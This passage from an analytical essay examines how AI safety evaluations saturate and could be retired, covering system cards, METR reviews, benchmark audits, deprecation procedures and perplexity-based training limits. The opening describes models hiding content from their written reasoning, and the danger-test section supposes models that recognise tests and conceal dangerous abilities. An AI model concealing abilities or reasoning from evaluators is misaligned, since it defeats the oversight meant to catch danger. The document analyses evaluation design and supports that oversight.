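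Counting how often a model mentions a test may also become less reliable, because a model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it. The UK institute found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. They can also do more without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. However, the institute explicitly told models to omit content, and it has no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use.

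### When developers saturate their own safety tests

A developer's system card describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 assessed, among other things, whether the model could do AI research by itself. The newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026) quotes the card's acknowledgement that the model had saturated most of the automated tests and that "they no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 is a higher tier of risk in Anthropic's safety scheme.

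These tests were useful mainly for ruling out danger. A low score was reassuring because a model that cannot finish short research tasks cannot replace a research team. A high score does not prove that a model can replace one, because real research also requires things that short tasks leave out. Once every new model scores high, the tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous.

Anthropic then relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Staff who use a model every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own employer's product. Their estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, which for someone who used to finish 10 tasks a month would mean finishing between 13 and 80.

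By September 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, this was partly because "our most concrete task-based evaluations have saturated" and partly because of early signs that AI might be speeding up the company's own work. Anthropic now relied on the broader judgements that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress for any sustained period and that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

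Outside reviewers also had to look beyond the benchmarks. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher and one task, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR signed off on them, so the evidence was not fully independent.

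Cybench is a cybersecurity test made up of hacking challenges, of which Anthropic ran 35. According to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 89% of these challenges, while both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved all of them. Anthropic considered the test no longer informative enough about leading models. It also reported results on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks based on flaws in real software.

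Biology tests have lost value for other reasons. One measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of 10 pathogens, so the test is far from saturated. Anthropic still intends to drop it because the grading can reject designs that might work and pass others that would not, so a change in score might not reflect any change in real danger.

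Two long virology tasks and a set of virology questions have a different weakness. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and 0.58 on the questions, where experts average 0.221. But Anthropic already assumed that earlier, generally weaker models could help people make known biological weapons, and it applied the matching safeguards to Mythos 5.1 as well. It is hard to imagine a score that would have led the company to remove those safeguards. By the decision-value rule, the tests were worth little for deciding whether to keep them, though an unexpectedly low score might have exposed a fault in the testing.

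Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its more expensive studies. It may skip trials that measure how much a model helps people if the model does not advance the state of the art, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

Anthropic relied heavily on human judges for the harder question of whether Mythos 5.1 could replace a world-leading specialist in designing new weapons. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness. Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. In another exercise, five biologists, working with experts in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', suggesting that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. These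 exercises are closer to real use than a quiz is, but the panels were tiny, and the chemists' disagreement shows how much the result can depend on who takes part.

### Audits and ceilings compared with medical trials

OpenAI, Anthropic and Vals AI gave up on tests because of audits, poor grading or scores near the maximum. They did not compare decisions made with the scores against decisions made without them, so these cases are not equivalent to a medical reversal, which requires a randomised trial.

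If a benchmark cannot separate the leading models, its results cannot help anyone choose among them, and a trial is hardly necessary to show this. Similarly, a medical test could not help the patients whose chance of disease stayed below the treatment threshold whatever the result. An audit that finds wrong answer keys is more like a study of a medical test's accuracy. It shows that the scores are unreliable but does not measure how many people made worse decisions because of them.

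The evidence is weakest for decisions about safeguards, because developers weigh a score alongside interviews, expert opinion and experience with earlier models. A saturated test may still improve or worsen these decisions. Researchers could give several panels the same file on a new model, include the saturated scores in a random half of the copies, and compare the safeguards the panels recommend. This would show whether the scores change decisions, but not whether they improve them, because the right answer might not be known for years. The staff surveys and expert panels that have partly replaced the tests need the same scrutiny, as did the blood test that partly replaced India's tuberculosis kits.

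Unlike most reversed medical practices, a benchmark can be useful at first and then stop being useful. The bleeding time test predicted surgical bleeding no better when doctors adopted it than when they gave it up. By OpenAI's account, SWE-bench Verified measured progress well at first but stopped doing so as models improved and learned its answers. The closest medical parallel is the premarital syphilis test, which also found fewer cases over time. Past usefulness is therefore a poor reason to keep using a benchmark, and AI benchmarks need rechecking far more often than blood tests do.

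## How an established AI evaluation regime could be retired

An evaluation regime is a set of AI evaluations together with the laws, company policies and habits that require or reward their use. Someone can deprecate a benchmark by publicly declaring that people should no longer use it, or developers can stop running it. How hard this is depends on what keeps the benchmark in use. Premarital syphilis tests lasted for decades because state laws required them. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require developers to evaluate their models but do not specify which tests to use.

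### What laws and company policies require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. San Joaquin and colleagues cite Article 55 as an example of laws that increasingly mandate benchmarks, but the article doesn't name any benchmarks, and developers could use other kinds of evaluation.

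A benchmark that every leading model passes is hard to describe as state of the art, so developers could cite the article as a reason to drop it. But the word "standardised" could keep such a benchmark in use, since replacing it may be slow if a standards body has written it into an official protocol.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with the Act. It specifies four kinds of risk that developers must assess, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, but lets them choose among methods such as question sets, adversarial testing and trials with human participants.

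California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must review the framework at least once a year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. They must also comply with it, so any test a developer includes is binding until the developer amends the framework. New York's RAISE Act also relies on safety plans that developers write themselves.

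| Rule | What it fixes | Who chooses the tests | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A duty to evaluate, including adversarial testing | The developer, within the "state of the art" | EU legislators |
| EU code of practice | Four kinds of risk to assess | The developer, from a range of methods | The EU's AI Office, working with companies and experts |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, reviewed yearly | The developer | The state legislature |
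| New York's RAISE Act | A written safety plan | The developer | The state legislature |
| Anthropic's own policy | Dangerous abilities and planned safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The laws grew partly out of the companies' own policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework, and describes these frameworks as a foundation for all three laws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use the frameworks to specify in advance which abilities would be dangerous and how test results will affect decisions.

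Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specifies which abilities matter but says the company cannot yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has them. For automated AI research, one threshold is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is that AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation. No single benchmark could show whether either threshold has been met.

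Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, so its own rules do little to stop it from dropping a test. It does face some outside scrutiny. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a further voluntary agreement from September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

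### Why developers keep some benchmarks and drop others

The law seldom protects a particular benchmark, so commercial habit does more to keep benchmarks in use. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that abandoning a benchmark may undermine a company's earlier claims and complicate its marketing. They also cite Meta's tuning of Llama 4 specifically for conversational benchmarks. Fame can also keep a benchmark in use. ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures, lasted partly because of its association with AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model.

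A benchmark stops being good marketing once scores stop rising. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, close to the limit set by errors in the answer key. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that companies then stopped publishing their MMLU scores, presumably because the scores had stopped improving. The companies de-adopted MMLU without declaring it deprecated. This was easy, but a company that drops a benchmark this way doesn't have to explain how people should read its old results.

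OpenAI has been more open. After withdrawing its support for SWE-bench Verified, it audited SWE-Bench Pro, the successor it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27% of the public tasks), while software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken (34%). Both figures may be too low, since the closer review covered only the flagged tasks.

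Some of the broken tasks rejected working code and others accepted incomplete fixes, so the errors could raise or lower scores. OpenAI retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement, but hoped experienced developers would write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

A developer can also retire the rule that attaches consequences to a test. Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to reducing risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and it requires a strong argument that a model is safe instead of setting safety levels in advance. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The person who led the redrafting felt that some old requirements "were distorting our safety efforts"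 (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

These reasons may be sound, but the change also freed Anthropic from commitments that could have been very expensive. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company will not keep. It also thinks whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

### A procedure for deprecating benchmarks

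San Joaquin and colleagues propose a procedure for deprecating a benchmark. The benchmark's creators could carry it out, or a government agency or industry body could do so if the creators refuse or have moved on. The procedure starts from seven possible reasons for deprecation. Deprecation can be partial, which means repairing the benchmark or dropping its bad parts, or full, which means abandoning it.

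| Reason | What has gone wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are near the maximum | Not specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised the answers | Often partial: remove leaked items |
| Statistical bias | A model can score well by always giving the commonest answer | Often partial: rebalance the items |
| Annotation errors | The answer key is wrong | Partial or full, depending on how many errors there are |
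| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test no longer resembles real use | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | Not specified |

In the assessment phase, reviewers regularly track scores, read published criticism and consult users to decide whether a benchmark still works. In the reporting phase, they publish the reasons for retiring it, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on interpreting past results. In the notification phase, they post a warning where people originally found the benchmark and alert its most important users directly.

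A test's creators can appeal its deprecation. At a minimum, they should get a contact person, a deadline for a decision and the chance to propose a repair instead of full deprecation, and the review board should include independent experts. In one of the paper's invented examples, a safety institute urgently deprecates a test of whether AI models help users make dangerous chemicals. The university group behind the test appeals and improves it to meet the institute's objections, and the institute directs users to the new version.

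The paper also sketches how the EU's AI Office could maintain a list of deprecated safety benchmarks. Developers selling models in the EU would have to update their technical reports within a set time after the office added a benchmark. The list would have more force than Choosing Wisely's lists, which doctors could ignore without consequence.

Most of the seven reasons, however, concern whether a score is accurate, and none concerns whether any score would change a decision. A fresh, carefully checked benchmark that nobody acts on would pass all seven. San Joaquin and colleagues also deliberately set no numerical thresholds and compare their criteria to case law, which builds up through precedent. That is reasonable for a field that changes quickly, but it leaves plenty of room for argument in an appeal.

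### Ending official acceptance of a result

The best medical precedent is Ontario's decision to stop paying for most vitamin D tests, which sharply reduced their use. A regulator could similarly stop accepting a deprecated benchmark as evidence that a developer had evaluated its model properly. Developers could still run the benchmark, but it would no longer help them comply with the law.

The effect would probably be smaller than in Ontario, because AI developers pay for their own evaluations and can still advertise the scores. Official acceptance matters most for tests that support a safety claim. For a coding benchmark, leaderboards and corporate customers have more influence than a regulator.

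Non-acceptance also has to be specific, because a benchmark that cannot separate leading models may still identify weak ones, just as some patients needed the vitamin D test. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend different deprecation lists for different uses, which would be less blunt than a payment ban.

### Review dates written into rules

A review date forces somebody to ask whether a test still works, but the medical evidence for review dates is indirect. Illinois quickly repealed its premarital HIV testing requirement without a special review date, probably because it had figures showing how little the testing found. A review without such figures might achieve little.

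Timing is a bigger difficulty for AI. SB 53's yearly review would suit a medical guideline, but scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 percentage points in eight months. A test that is useful at one annual review could be nearly useless well before the next. Reviews would be better tied to events, such as the release of a new model or the point at which the top two models score too close together to separate. At each review, the developer would have to report what the test contributed to its last few decisions.

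The rule must also cover the case where nobody completes the review. Official acceptance could lapse for a benchmark that developers use mainly in marketing. But automatic expiry of a test for dangerous abilities would reward a developer for doing nothing.

### Naming a successor

People who still have to make the decision need a replacement, but a bad one can repeat the original mistake, as happened after India banned its tuberculosis antibody kits. Replacements for coding benchmarks have had similar problems. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional notice deprecating the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and recommending SWE-bench Verified instead. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that recommendation too.

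OpenAI attributes many of the faults in both benchmarks to how they were built. The tasks came from the history of software projects, where programmers wrote tests to check a particular change, not to accept every correct solution. A successor built the same way was likely to have the same problem. Before recommending a replacement, a developer should audit it as thoroughly as the benchmark it replaces. AI agents have made such audits cheaper.

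Waiting for a perfect successor would be a mistake too. Parkland Hospital abolished its inpatient stool test without replacing it because doctors already knew what to do next. A company choosing a coding model could likewise try the leading candidates on its own work. A named successor matters more when a safety decision has no other good evidence behind it.

### Comparing decisions with and without the test

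This measure most resembles the trials that produced medical reversals. It could use the panel experiment described earlier, with the disputed result included in only half of the files. If the panels recommend the same safeguards with and without the result, it probably adds little to the other evidence.

The number of cases limits what such a study can show. If researchers review 20 past decisions and removing the test result changes none of them, the test could still matter in up to 14% of decisions, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 60 decisions, and few developers have made that many about comparable models. Researchers could add invented cases, including some in which the test result is the only sign of danger. These cases would also show whether panels notice the result when it matters.

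Nobody appears to have used this method to retire an AI evaluation. But it is much cheaper than a medical trial with thousands of patients, and it could be used before a regulator stops accepting a test or a developer drops it.

### When the developer gains by dropping the test

Doctors, laboratories and manufacturers often earn money from a low-value test, so reformers in medicine mostly worry that a useless test will stay in use. AI developers have a similar reason to keep a benchmark that makes their models look good. But a test for dangerous abilities takes staff time, can delay a release and may lead to expensive safeguards, so the developer may profit from ending it.

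The closest medical parallel is Medicare's WISeR pilot, whose contractors can profit from refusing care and must have a clinician review each refusal. By the same logic, a developer should arguably be free to drop a marketing benchmark on its own but should need outside agreement to drop a danger test. The outside reviewers would need access to the results and the developer's reasoning, and should be able to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

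### A danger test that has never gone off

The main objection to retiring safety evaluations is that a test can be useful even if no model has ever triggered it. The test may be broken, or no model may have had the dangerous ability it is meant to detect. The number of past detections does little to show which explanation is correct.

Suppose that one new model in 200 has a dangerous ability that its developer would otherwise miss. A test detects the ability in 80% of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 5% of the rest. Adding safeguards to a dangerous model is worth 1,000 units, and adding them to a harmless one wastes 10. The formula for the decision value of a medical test then gives

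0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.995 × 0.05 × 10

or about 3.5 units per model, before the cost of testing. This is a useful test, yet there is a 33% chance that it will stay silent through 20 models in a row.

Now suppose that newer models recognise the test and hide the ability, so that it detects only 10% of dangerous models. The test's value falls almost to zero, but the chance of 20 negative results rises only to 36%. A developer with 20 negative results therefore can barely tell whether its test is useful or nearly worthless. Cost per infection found was a fair way to judge premarital HIV testing because officials could count the infections, but cost per detection would be a poor way to judge a test for a rare catastrophe.

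Retiring such a test requires more evidence than a record of finding nothing. One kind of evidence would show that the test misses the dangerous ability it is meant to detect. Researchers could run it on a model that they know has the ability, including a version that they have told to hide it. If the test doesn't detect the ability, it needs repair or replacement. For some abilities, a deliberately dangerous model would be too risky to create, so researchers would have to substitute a harmless ability, which makes the check less convincing.

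The other kind of evidence would show that no result could change a decision. Tests of whether a model can help with known chemical or biological weapons nearly meet this standard, because Anthropic has committed in its policy to maintain or improve its existing protections, though a result might influence whether it strengthens them. The case for retiring tests of novel weapons or automated research is weaker, because their results could still lead to new safeguards.

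When a good trial contradicts a medical practice, those who defend the practice bear the burden of proof. For an AI test meant to detect danger, the burden should start with whoever wants to remove it, since wrongly removing a working test could do far more harm than running a useless one for another year. But that risk doesn't justify keeping every test forever. Old tests take up staff time, and a test that doesn't work can do harm if people treat a passing result as proof of safety.

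One compromise is to keep running cheap automated tests but not count the absence of an alarm in a model's favour. An unexpected alarm would still prompt an investigation. This would work less well for expensive studies with human participants, where the people running them should have to show that the results could change something.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

It is easier to decide how to retire a measure before companies have built rules around it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a new measure for a much more important purpose than ranking models. He suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026).

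Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss, which in this case is about 0.69. They calculate it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took its measurements on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99.

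Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree not to cross successive limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A general measure may give warning of a danger that nobody has thought to test for, and, unlike many benchmarks, it would be tied to a decision about whether to continue training.

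The reply came on 4 December from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures Kaplan used:

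| OpenAI models compared | Loss | Anthropic's overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

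The ability scores are Anthropic's own, but other evidence supports the main criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models whose weights anyone can download, abilities at a fixed perplexity still improved 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for them, especially if a cap pushed developers to focus more on the later stages of training.

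Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. For example, if two models have the same total loss of 70 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, and the one that splits it into 125 has a loss of 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a shared set of texts that none of them had trained on.

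*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. It proves that if a model of a common type predicts some text accurately and confidently, it must have low perplexity on another text that it gets wrong. It also shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. These results are a reason to be cautious about using perplexity to measure ability, but they reveal little about how often the problem arises in practice.

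Perplexity still has some use despite these problems. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural basis for limits. Pachocki never proposed using it alone. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would cover more of the danger, but ability tests saturate, a model may recognise a test of evasion, and estimates of the research speed-up depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

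The two companies can still settle these questions fairly easily. Once several developers have signed an agreement based on perplexity, any change will need the consent of companies close to the limit and of rivals that are not, and each will favour the measure that suits it. The agreement should therefore specify from the start who may replace the measure and what evidence would require replacing it. For example, it could require a replacement if two models with nearly the same perplexity differ widely in ability, as GPT-4o and o1 already do by Kaplan's figures.
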